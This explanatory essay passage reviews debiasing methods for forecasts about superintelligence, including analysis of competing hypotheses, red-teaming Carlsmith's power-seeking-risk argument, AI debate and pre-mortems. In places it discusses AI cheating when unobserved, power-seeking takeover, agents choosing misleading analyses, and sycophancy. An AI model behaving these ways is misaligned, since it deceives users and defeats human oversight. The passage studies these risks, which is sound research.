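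George Loewenstein later described the results more modestly, telling Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that having both sides list the holes in their own case helped "a bit", but that writing an essay about the other side's point of view did not work. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, which may explain the difference. The weaknesses were all in the file, and to list them, students had to consider facts they had passed over. But someone can write a good essay for an opponent without conceding that anything is wrong with their own case.

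### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

The method failed with practicing lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, studied 481 American lawyers who each had a case due for trial in six to twelve months. The lawyers stated the least they would count as a win and their probability of doing at least that well. The researchers interviewed them again after the cases ended.

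On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting their goals, and 57% did. The most confident were the furthest off. About 70% of those who were 86 to 100% sure met their goals, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest.

Before asking for a probability, the researchers had 212 of the lawyers, chosen at random, give reasons why they might fail. This group's average forecast was 64.3%, the same as that of the other 269. With groups of this size, the true effect is unlikely to be more than about 4 percentage points, roughly half the reduction the lawyers needed. Among lawyers who put their chances above 60%, both groups averaged about 76% and were overconfident.

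The only difference appeared among the 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less. In this group, the lawyers who had first listed reasons they might fail were well calibrated, while the others were much too pessimistic. There is no obvious reason why thinking about failure would reduce pessimism, so the difference may well be due to chance.

Some of the lists were probably not very thorough. Eighteen lawyers would not give any reason why they might lose. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues sorted the first reason each lawyer gave. Of these reasons, 38% concerned the facts of the case and 25% concerned judges and juries, such as their unpredictability. Only 3% concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side.

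This study also shows why the prediction should be in writing. In the second interview, 66% of the lawyers said they had met their minimum goal, but only 57% had met the minimum they had originally stated.

### Why the two results differ

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the lawyers resisted because the cases were their own. The MBA students had just received their side and would give it up when the class ended. A lawyer has a client, a reputation and months of work invested in winning.

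Later studies are consistent with this but don't prove it. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 law students an updated version of the motorcycle case, in which the plaintiff wanted $150,000, and had them act as lawyers for one side. Among students who didn't list the weaknesses in their case, those on the plaintiff's side expected the judge to award $8,172 more than those on the defendant's side did. Among students who did list them, the plaintiff's side expected $3,065 less, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But the $8,172 gap was barely distinguishable from chance, so there was not much bias to remove.

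In a 2023 experiment, 166 people advised one side or the other in a legal dispute. The claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than the defendants' advisers did. The researchers reduced the bias by warning people about it, having them consider the other side's perspective, and having them use dialectical bootstrapping, in which people assume their first estimate is wrong, make a second one and average the two. Like the MBA students, these participants were working on a case they had been given.

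The lawyers may also have had less to learn from making a list. A student who has skimmed 27 pages can easily miss a damaging fact, but a lawyer preparing for trial has probably known the worst facts for months. The lawyer's error would be in weighing those facts, and listing them does not change how much weight they get. Lawyers can also do something about a weakness once they notice it, such as preparing a shaky witness, so they have some excuse for not lowering their forecasts every time they find one.

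People who work on AI resemble the lawyers more than the students. They chose their side or have held it for years, and they have heard the main objections many times. Nobody has tested the method on predictions about superintelligence, but listing counterarguments will probably help a well-known advocate of either the benevolence claim or the catastrophe claim very little. It should help more with someone who recently read one persuasive book and has not yet looked for its weak points.

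Stark and Milyavsky also asked the law students what settlement would be fair, whatever the judge decided. The two sides' answers were $16,351 apart when students hadn't listed weaknesses and $15,684 apart when they had. Listing weaknesses changed what students expected a neutral judge to do, but had little effect on what they thought was fair. Similarly, a person might become less sure that a superintelligence would be kind and remain just as sure that companies ought to build one.

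### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence services use a more elaborate version of the method. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. Analysts list all the reasonable hypotheses, list the evidence, and draw up a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. They mark whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then remove any evidence that fits all of them equally well. Next they rank the hypotheses by how little evidence counts against them, and check whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful pieces of evidence. Finally they report how likely every hypothesis is, including the unlikely ones, and say what future events would change their minds.

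Here is a matrix for the benevolence claim and two rivals. The first hypothesis is the claim itself, that intelligence brings goodness. The second is that an AI system pursues whatever goals its training gave it, however intelligent it is. The third is that an AI system behaves well only while people can stop it. The first row is a familiar observation, and the other rows are results that researchers might get from tests.

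| Evidence | Intelligence brings goodness | Training sets the goals | Good behavior lasts only under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models usually give humane advice | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A model explains why cheating is wrong, then cheats when it thinks nobody is watching | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Models behave just as well when they are sure nobody can stop them | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
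| Two equally capable models, one trained on kind examples and one on ruthless ones, turn out equally kind | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

The humane advice does little to separate the three hypotheses, so an optimist should be looking for results like the last one.

But a matrix of this kind can also mislead. Suppose an AI is 90% likely to give humane advice if intelligence brings goodness, and 60% likely if training sets its goals. Humane advice "fits" both hypotheses, so an analyst would remove it from the matrix, although by Bayes' rule it should multiply the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 1.5. The matrix also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was at the start. And someone who strongly wants a hypothesis to be true can still mark "fits" where an opponent would mark "conflicts".

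Heuer calls the procedure "surprisingly effective" and "proven", but for many years hardly anyone tested it rigorously. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. Both groups judged the probabilities of several hypotheses in a problem whose correct answer the researchers could calculate. Analysts using the matrix were better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were more consistent with one another and slightly more accurate.

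Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked at how the 50 analysts in that experiment reached their answers. Those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps and were less likely than the others to use the starting probabilities they had been given. The evidence that the method reduced bias was mixed. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they count as one test.

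Other researchers have had no more success. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that the method did not reduce people's tendency to favor evidence for their existing beliefs. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants judged a criminal case with or without the method. Both groups leaned toward evidence of innocence, so the researchers did not see the bias they had hoped to reduce. Participants also seemed not to apply the method properly.

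Simple arithmetic helped the analysts far more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A person working alone can do the first step. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a superintelligence will be benevolent and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will not. One simple correction is to divide both by their total of 120%, which gives 58% and 42%.

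### Which objections should change the number

Suppose someone gives the benevolence claim a probability of 70% and then writes down three objections:

- Nobody can be certain about the future.
- Any machine can malfunction.
- A superintelligence might see what is right and not care.

The first is a token objection, because a probability of 70% already allows for uncertainty and the same sentence would apply to any forecast. The lawyers who worried about unpredictable juries may have had the same problem, since juries are unpredictable in strong cases too. An objection this general can show that 99% is too high, but it gives no reason to move from 70% to 60%.

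The second is more specific but still barely addresses this claim. Its author would need to explain why a malfunction is likely and why a system far more capable than its makers would fail to correct it.

The third objection is to a premise the claim depends on. Its effect is easiest to see if the person gives each premise its own probability. Spamann cites an experiment by Mark Schweizer that used a similar method. Participants estimated the separate ingredients of a calculation and then saw the result, and this eliminated the bias that comes from taking a side.

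Suppose the person gives 89% to each of the claim's three premises (moral truths exist, a superintelligence would find them, and it would act on them), assuming each time that the earlier ones hold. The claim as a whole then comes out at about 70%:

0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.70

People often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. An AI system could likewise learn what is right as one more fact about the world, without any wish to act on it. If this persuades the person to lower the third premise to 50%, the claim falls to about 40%:

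0.89 × 0.89 × 0.50 ≈ 0.40

A defender can reply that a fully rational mind is, by definition, moved by what it sees to be right. That definition makes the third premise safe, but it is no longer obvious that a superintelligence would be fully rational in this sense. It might be excellent at science, strategy and persuasion without being moved by what it sees to be right. The person making the prediction still has to estimate the probability of this, since the doubt now applies to another part of the argument.

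An objection should not count twice. If the person had already considered moral indifference when they settled on 70%, writing it down is no reason to lower that figure, unless they now see that they gave it too little weight. This makes the method easy to evade, because anyone can claim to have already taken an objection into account. A person who claims this about every objection on the list might ask what they would have said before reading it, and whether any objection could have changed their prediction.

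The new figure of 40% also applies only to the benevolence claim, not to every way things could go well. A superintelligence might treat people kindly because its developers trained it successfully. Someone who gives up the claim can still be hopeful for that reason, but their hope then depends on the developers' skill, so they should look for evidence about that skill.

A long list can itself bias the estimate, because people tend to judge an event more likely when someone breaks it down into separate possibilities. Mandel and colleagues found this tendency in analysts whether or not they used the matrix. A pessimist who writes down twelve ways for benevolence to fail may therefore lower its estimated probability too far, particularly if several of them are the same worry in different words. Merging the duplicates first, and then checking that the chances of success and failure add up to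 100%, keeps the length of the list from skewing the estimate.

The catastrophe claim is harder to defend in the same exercise, because "almost certainly" leaves little room for objections. Suppose a proponent gives the claim 95%, and the best objection they write down is that developers might find and correct dangerous goals in weaker systems before any system is strong enough to resist. If they think this has a 20% chance of preventing the catastrophe, they can't give the claim more than 80%. To keep 95%, they have to argue that all the ways of avoiding disaster, including the ones they haven't thought of, add up to no more than 5%.

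## Having outside critics attack the argument

People who list objections to their own prediction can only write down the ones they think of and are willing to admit. Other people will think of different ones. Red-teaming means having people attack a plan or an argument on purpose to find its weak points, as armies and computer security firms have long done. For a prediction about superintelligence, it has four steps:

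1. The author writes the argument as numbered premises that together lead to the conclusion.
2. The author gives each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true.
3. Critics who gain nothing from either answer attack the premises and give their own probabilities.
4. The author publishes the objections and replies to them.

Numbered premises make critics say which step they reject, instead of just calling the conclusion alarmist or naive. Publication lets readers notice when the author has ignored an objection. The probabilities have to be conditional because of the rule for combining them:

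P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose three safeguards against a dangerous AI each have a 50% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. But if all three depend on whether developers can recognize a deceptive system, they may always fail together, which would make that chance 50%.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

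The easiest critic to find is a devil's advocate, a colleague the group assigns to argue the other side. This seems better than having no critic. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate attacked an expert's advice than when they had only the advice.

A critic who really disagrees seems to be even more useful than a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that sincere dissent led people to produce more and better ideas than any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy they tried. In related work from the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found signs that a devil's advocate can backfire by prompting people to think of more support for the view they already hold. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups whose members sincerely disagreed were less inclined to pick material that supported their first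 choice when choosing what to read before a decision. Devil's advocacy was less effective at reducing this bias.

One likely reason is that a group can treat a devil's advocate's points as part of the job and wait for the person to finish, while a sincere critic will keep pressing until someone gives a good answer. None of these experiments tested whether dissent makes long-range forecasts more accurate.

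Sincere critics of a claim about superintelligence are hard to use for red-teaming because they usually have a stake in it. A computer scientist who has publicly called the catastrophe claim absurd will attack it energetically but would be embarrassed to find it convincing. Assigning a neutral person to the role doesn't fully solve this, since Spamann's law students moved toward whichever side they had to argue. A more practical solution is to invite sincere critics from both sides, so that they at least don't all have a stake in the same conclusion.

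### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith went through most of these steps with *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. More power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI system with the wrong goals might try to take power from people and keep it. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 this would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

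The systems in question, which don't have to be superintelligent, must make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft. Carlsmith eventually published twelve of the reviews and some replies. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had 21 superforecasters (generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments) assess the same premises. The table shows Carlsmith's original probabilities, the superforecasters' medians from May 2023, and the answers of the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. They were, respectively, the least and most worried of the reviewers who gave figures for all six premises.

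| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
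| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Carlsmith acknowledged that his 5% estimate was unstable. It moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and using low or high values for every premise gave results from 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

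The 5% accounts for the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. The catastrophe claim assumes that someone does build a superintelligence, so a fairer comparison leaves out the premises about feasibility and incentives. Carlsmith's other four figures multiply to about 10%, still far from "almost certainly". Nate Soares, one of the twelve reviewers, used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. Leaving out the 85% for feasibility gives 90%.

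### What the critics disagreed about

The twelve reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from one in five million to more than 77%, and half of them gave 2% or less. A reader could find a thoughtful critic to support almost any conclusion, so the reviewers' probabilities for each premise are more informative than their overall probabilities. Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agreed about whether such systems would be possible by 2070. They disagreed mainly about whether safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. Kokotajlo's probability for that premise was 750 times Thorstad's.

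The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Their median probabilities for those premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his figures. But they thought it much less likely than he did that the resulting systems would do enormous damage and that people would then fail to contain them. An argument meant to change their minds should focus on containment, since they already largely accept that the technical problem is hard.

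The critics also disagreed with Carlsmith about the premise that losing power would be a catastrophe, which he admitted he hadn't thought about very much. He gave it 95%, but the superforecasters gave it only 40%. The benevolence claim bears on this premise, because people could lose control to a benevolent superintelligence and still have a good future. Carlsmith called "intrinsic rightness" a bad reason to expect AI systems to converge on the same goals, but the reviewer Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50%, partly because the systems' values might turn out to be better than ours.

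In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith replied that this premise is largely a question of ethics, so the forecasters' skill gave him little reason to defer to them. That's reasonable, but it also means that nobody's forecasting record can settle one of the main questions about the benevolence claim.

Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems Carlsmith described would be feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance that anyone would have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith doubted that this explained so large a gap. He had warned in the report that the premises were too imprecise to forecast properly.

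The reviewers also had more of a stake in the argument than ideal critics would. Soares helped lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on preventing this kind of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, collected the reviews and funded the work with superforecasters. An academic economist wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format as the others. The procedure did make criticism fairly easy. Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) states that answers would go to Carlsmith by default to help improve the next version, but that reviewers could email anything private separately.

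Carlsmith saw a similar problem in his own position. The people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected" for being worried about it, and so was he, since he had chosen to write the report. He tried to allow for this in his estimates but said it was difficult.

### How a list of steps can favor one answer

Several reviewers objected to the format itself. In a 2016 post, Yudkowsky had described the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a person makes almost anything look improbable by breaking it into stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them.

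Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Someone who has passed four stages is probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and it is hard to account for this fully before the four victories happen.

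Yudkowsky also pointed out that people forget an event can happen by a route that skips some of the stages, and that they avoid extreme probabilities even when these are justified. A motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the choice of format matters. Suppose someone feels comfortable saying 70% about almost any uncertain step. If they list five steps that must all happen for superintelligence to destroy humanity, the risk comes out at 17%:

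0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

If they instead list five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, they get a 17% chance of survival and an 83% risk, without having learned anything new about AI. Soares wanted Carlsmith's argument to treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. This may well describe the problem better, but it also favors the conclusion Soares already held.

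Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. He rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, and again in terms of things going well, and got about the same answer each time. He acknowledged that this was a weak test, because he adjusted the figures to be consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A better test is to ask critics for an overall probability as well as one for each premise. Kokotajlo's answers for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall answer was 1%. The product of a group's medians can differ from its median overall answer even if every member is consistent, so this gap is weaker evidence of a problem than Kokotajlo's.

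Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's post about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman defended multiplying the probabilities in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replying that they were all conditional and that no alternative route was likely enough to matter. He answered the charge of motivated skepticism by saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would be high enough for him to sign up. He added that businesses routinely multiply the chances that a customer will complete each step toward a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can check their estimate for each step against thousands of customers, which nobody can do for a superintelligence.

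People may also make the opposite error. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Van Gelder (2016) discusses the common finding that people fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. He suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain it. In ordinary life, success at one stage often makes the next more likely, so people may be applying a sensible habit where it doesn't fit.

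Leaving out alternative routes to disaster also lowers the estimate. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% risk. The blogger knew about the fallacy and argued that each probability already assumed the earlier stages. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that this doesn't account for missing routes. A single rogue system might do the damage even if most systems behave well, or people might gradually lose their influence without any system trying to seize it. Carlsmith accepted the same point about his own argument, calling the product a lower bound and saying he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit the premises.

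Adding routes can inflate an estimate just as easily. The forum writer TFD describes this in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. If someone lists ten separate ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each 5%, the total is 50%. If each should get 1%, the total should be 10%, but 5% and 1% both sound modest for an unlikely event. TFD notes that people rarely do this sum openly. More often, they call the case for disaster "disjunctive", meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a high total.

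Harms shows that a long chain can also exaggerate danger. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63% chance of doom, even if they know nothing specific about a year like 2093.

An argument's format can be chosen to favor a high or a low estimate, so its author shouldn't be the only person to choose it. A critic could write a rival version with different premises, and both people could then use each version to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If someone gets 5% from one and 60% from the other, they have a contradiction to resolve before anyone needs to discuss their motives.

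### What the criticism changed

The reviews don't seem to explain why Carlsmith's estimate rose. Two of the twelve were added late, in October 2022 and July 2023, and seven of the other ten gave overall figures below 5%. Carlsmith's notes announcing the increase give no reason for it.

Carlsmith explained that he had lowered his estimate in response to the superforecasters, but not by much, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on such long-range questions was unproven. But he also, in effect, applied the stricter version of the turnabout test to himself, reasoning that if high numbers from them would have made him more worried, low numbers had to make him less worried.

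How much Carlsmith should have changed his estimate depends on what he had expected the reviewers to say. He thought he would have predicted numbers lower than his own, which would justify only a small change, but he hadn't written a prediction down. Anyone who commissions reviews can easily avoid this problem by recording beforehand what they expect the critics to say and how they would respond to a surprise.

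The criticism led to a new question in the superforecasters' survey, citing Soares, about whether multiplying the probabilities of their premises gave a different answer from estimating the overall probability directly.

The published replies also show which arguments had some effect. Soares claimed that an AI system's abilities would probably jump as its thinking improved, and gave two illustrations. The first was that understanding 90% of how to build a microscopic machine doesn't give you 90% of what the machine could do. Carlsmith wasn't sure, since early airplanes flew badly before they flew well. The second was that a person could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that they couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found this more convincing. A reader learns more from such an exchange than from the two people's estimates of 77% and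 5%.

Prize contests can attract critics whom the author doesn't know and give them a reason to write down objections they would otherwise keep to themselves. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays that might change its thinking about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But the organization being criticized also chose the winners, and judges might prefer an interesting objection to one that threatened their views. The judges don't seem to have published their estimates from before and after reading the entries, so the contest's effect on their beliefs is unknown.

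*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay by Bates on Open Philanthropy's website, is an example of the kind of objection an outsider can contribute. It argues that people have poor intuitions about chains of uncertain probabilities and therefore underestimate how likely a low-risk world is. Suppose an argument for risk needs three premises to be true, and each is equally likely to deserve a probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk is 12.5%, but in seven of the eight possible combinations the risk is about 8% or less, and in the eighth it is 73%. Critics should ask for both the average and the chance of a low-risk world, because an optimist could truthfully report only that we probably live in a low-risk world, and a pessimist only the average.

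### AI models as critics

An AI model can be a biased critic, even though it has no career or friends to protect and can attack an argument at any hour at little cost. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four AI agents, systems that can write and run their own code, on tasks in medicine, elections and geopolitics. Yang first measured which conclusions each agent already considered likely. In 1,800 runs, the agents then analyzed identical data under different labels. They generally leaned toward the conclusion they had already considered more likely.

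In the medical task, the agents had 20,000 artificial health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The label on the exposure was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". Yang had built a real harmful effect into the data, which the correct analysis would show. An analysis that also adjusted for follow-up visits and medication after the exposure would hide some or all of the effect. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the misleading kind of analysis in 6% of runs when the label was alcohol and 66% when it was a vaccine.

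An honest analyst might think that alcohol and vaccines call for different methods. To test this, Yang built a second set of data in which the exposure was harmless and the misleading analysis made it look harmful. Two of the agents now sometimes chose that analysis for alcohol (12% and 20% of runs) and never for vaccines. A fixed opinion about the right method can't easily explain this reversal. Yang still calls the evidence for motivated reasoning only "suggestive", and defines the term more loosely than usual, as handling evidence selectively in favor of what the agent already believed. The experiment doesn't show that the agents wanted a particular answer.

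GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the misleading analysis in either version, though its answers did shift with the label in the election task. Clearer instructions reduced the bias in GLM-5.2. With the original instructions, it found harm 88 percentage points more often for alcohol than for vaccines. The gap fell to 54 points when Yang specified which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

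No one designed these tasks to resemble an argument about superintelligence, where the evidence is verbal and there is no correct analysis to find. Such an argument leaves more room for a model's prior opinion to affect its judgment. To check for this, a user can ask the model to estimate how likely the conclusion is before showing it the argument, and can then submit a second version that reaches the opposite conclusion by similar steps. Consulting several models is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because their agreement may just reflect a shared starting opinion. In the medical and election tasks, all four of Yang's agents ranked the possible conclusions in the same order.

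Models also tend to agree with their user, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer flattering or persuasive answers to true ones (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). In a 2023 study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants gave more favorable feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it and less favorable feedback when the user said they disliked it. Those assistants are now old, but a believer in the catastrophe claim who asks a model to check "my argument" may still get a few polite objections and a compliment. Presenting the argument as a stranger's, without revealing which answer one hopes for, should help.

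Language models may be more useful for preparing an argument than for judging it. Many people have explained their views on AI risk only in interviews, where premises are scattered or missing. A model could list the premises in a transcript and mark which ones the speaker stated and which ones the argument requires but the speaker left unstated. The list should include the passage each premise rests on. The speaker should then check the list, because a model trained on many arguments about AI might supply a familiar premise that this speaker would reject.

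### When people judge a debate between AIs

Another approach is to have two AI models argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for mistakes. Two recent experiments appear to give conflicting evidence about whether this works.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In others, the judge talked to a single AI adviser that argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong half the time.

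| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate also improved calibration. The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to one adviser. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and considerably worse after talking to one adviser.

The benefit was clearest for judges with mainstream views, who were 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. About half of that gap arose because the adviser made them less accurate. For the skeptics, the advantage was under 5 points and could have been due to chance. This matters for predictions about superintelligence, because the people who most need a critic may be those who strongly hold unusual views.

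Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary length, impressive jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Readers were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

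The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with an unreliable adviser whom nobody contradicted, and found debate better. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tricks, and found that the tricks worked. Their study had no group without a debate, so it can't show that debate is worse than the alternatives. They also told the models to use the tricks and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. But a model trained to win debates might discover better tricks.

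An opponent is most useful when the main adviser is often wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used an AI model that was right on 75% of the questions, and told participants that it was usually right. Showing participants arguments for both answers did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. Debate may therefore help with predictions about superintelligence, but nobody knows how often an adviser's predictions there are wrong.

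All three experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could score the judges. They couldn't score judges in a debate on whether a superintelligence would be kind or deadly, but they could still look for errors by comparing randomly assigned groups, as Spamann did with the law students. One group of judges could hear the argument for the catastrophe claim first and another could hear it second. In other versions, one side could add jargon or padding without changing its reasons.

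## Pre-mortems, or assuming the prediction has failed

In a pre-mortem, people assume that their plan or prediction has already failed, and then explain why. They act as their own critics, so the group doesn't need to find outsiders who disagree. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for project teams. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he argued that projects fail partly because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning.

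### Klein's procedure

Klein's 2003 book gives fuller instructions, which NWS's *The Pre-Mortem* summarizes for the US National Weather Service. A session takes about an hour.

1. The leader makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete disaster. The ball doesn't show why.
3. Everyone spends three minutes writing down possible reasons, alone and in silence.
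4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, and they keep going around until someone has recorded every reason on every list.
5. The team changes the plan to deal with the two or three most serious problems and arranges another meeting about the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list and looks for early signs of trouble.

Having participants write alone keeps the first speaker from setting the direction for everyone else. And once the leader has declared the plan a failure, finding fault with it no longer looks disloyal. Klein describes a team preparing software for military planners. One member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, but in the pre-mortem he pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

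When a pre-mortem is about a prediction, people use the fifth step to revise their probability rather than a plan. The staff of an AI company might assume that it is 2050 and their superintelligence has turned against people. One of them might write that the company tested only for dangers it already knew about. The staff of an AI safety charity would assume that in 2050 superintelligences built by present methods are everywhere and people are doing well. One of them might write that the charity relied too much on experiments designed to provoke bad behavior. Either comment could be awkward to make at an ordinary staff meeting.

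People can still use a pre-mortem to get what they want. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems in government, warn that some participants may use one to weaken a plan, and that the results may leak. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That last precaution doesn't suit forecasters, because without a record nobody can check how their probabilities changed.

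### Where the 30% figure comes from

The method relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Klein thinks people overlook problems because they unconsciously assume their plan will work. Someone asked whether a superintelligence might turn out to be cruel can answer "probably not" and stop there, but if they are told to assume it did and explain why, they have to think of a chain of causes.

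Klein's evidence was a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, the study found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and many guides to the method repeat the figure.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in one study gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good or correct. Someone who would normally list ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could all be wrong.

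### Do people find better reasons?

Later studies did look at quality. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) with 111 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. Those who did a pre-mortem came up with more and better ideas about possible fraud than those who brainstormed.

The most informative comparison with brainstorming is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams, which had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics judged the teams' work without knowing which method each had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as creative and plausible.

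The researchers had based the plan on a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against serious problems the original planners had missed. The pre-mortem teams found more of these problems. This is the best evidence that the method helps people find correct reasons, although a team that lists more risks also has more chances to include the right ones. The teams didn't have to estimate how likely each risk was, which is the hardest part of forecasting.

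A pre-mortem may not be much better than imagining the worst case. In a 2017 experiment, 72 people used one method or the other to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task, and there was no detectable difference between the methods in the number of reasons people gave. In a follow-up, 82 people evaluated a complicated plan that was new to them, and those who did a pre-mortem gave more reasons. The experiments differed in other ways, but the results fit the earlier contrast between students and practicing lawyers.

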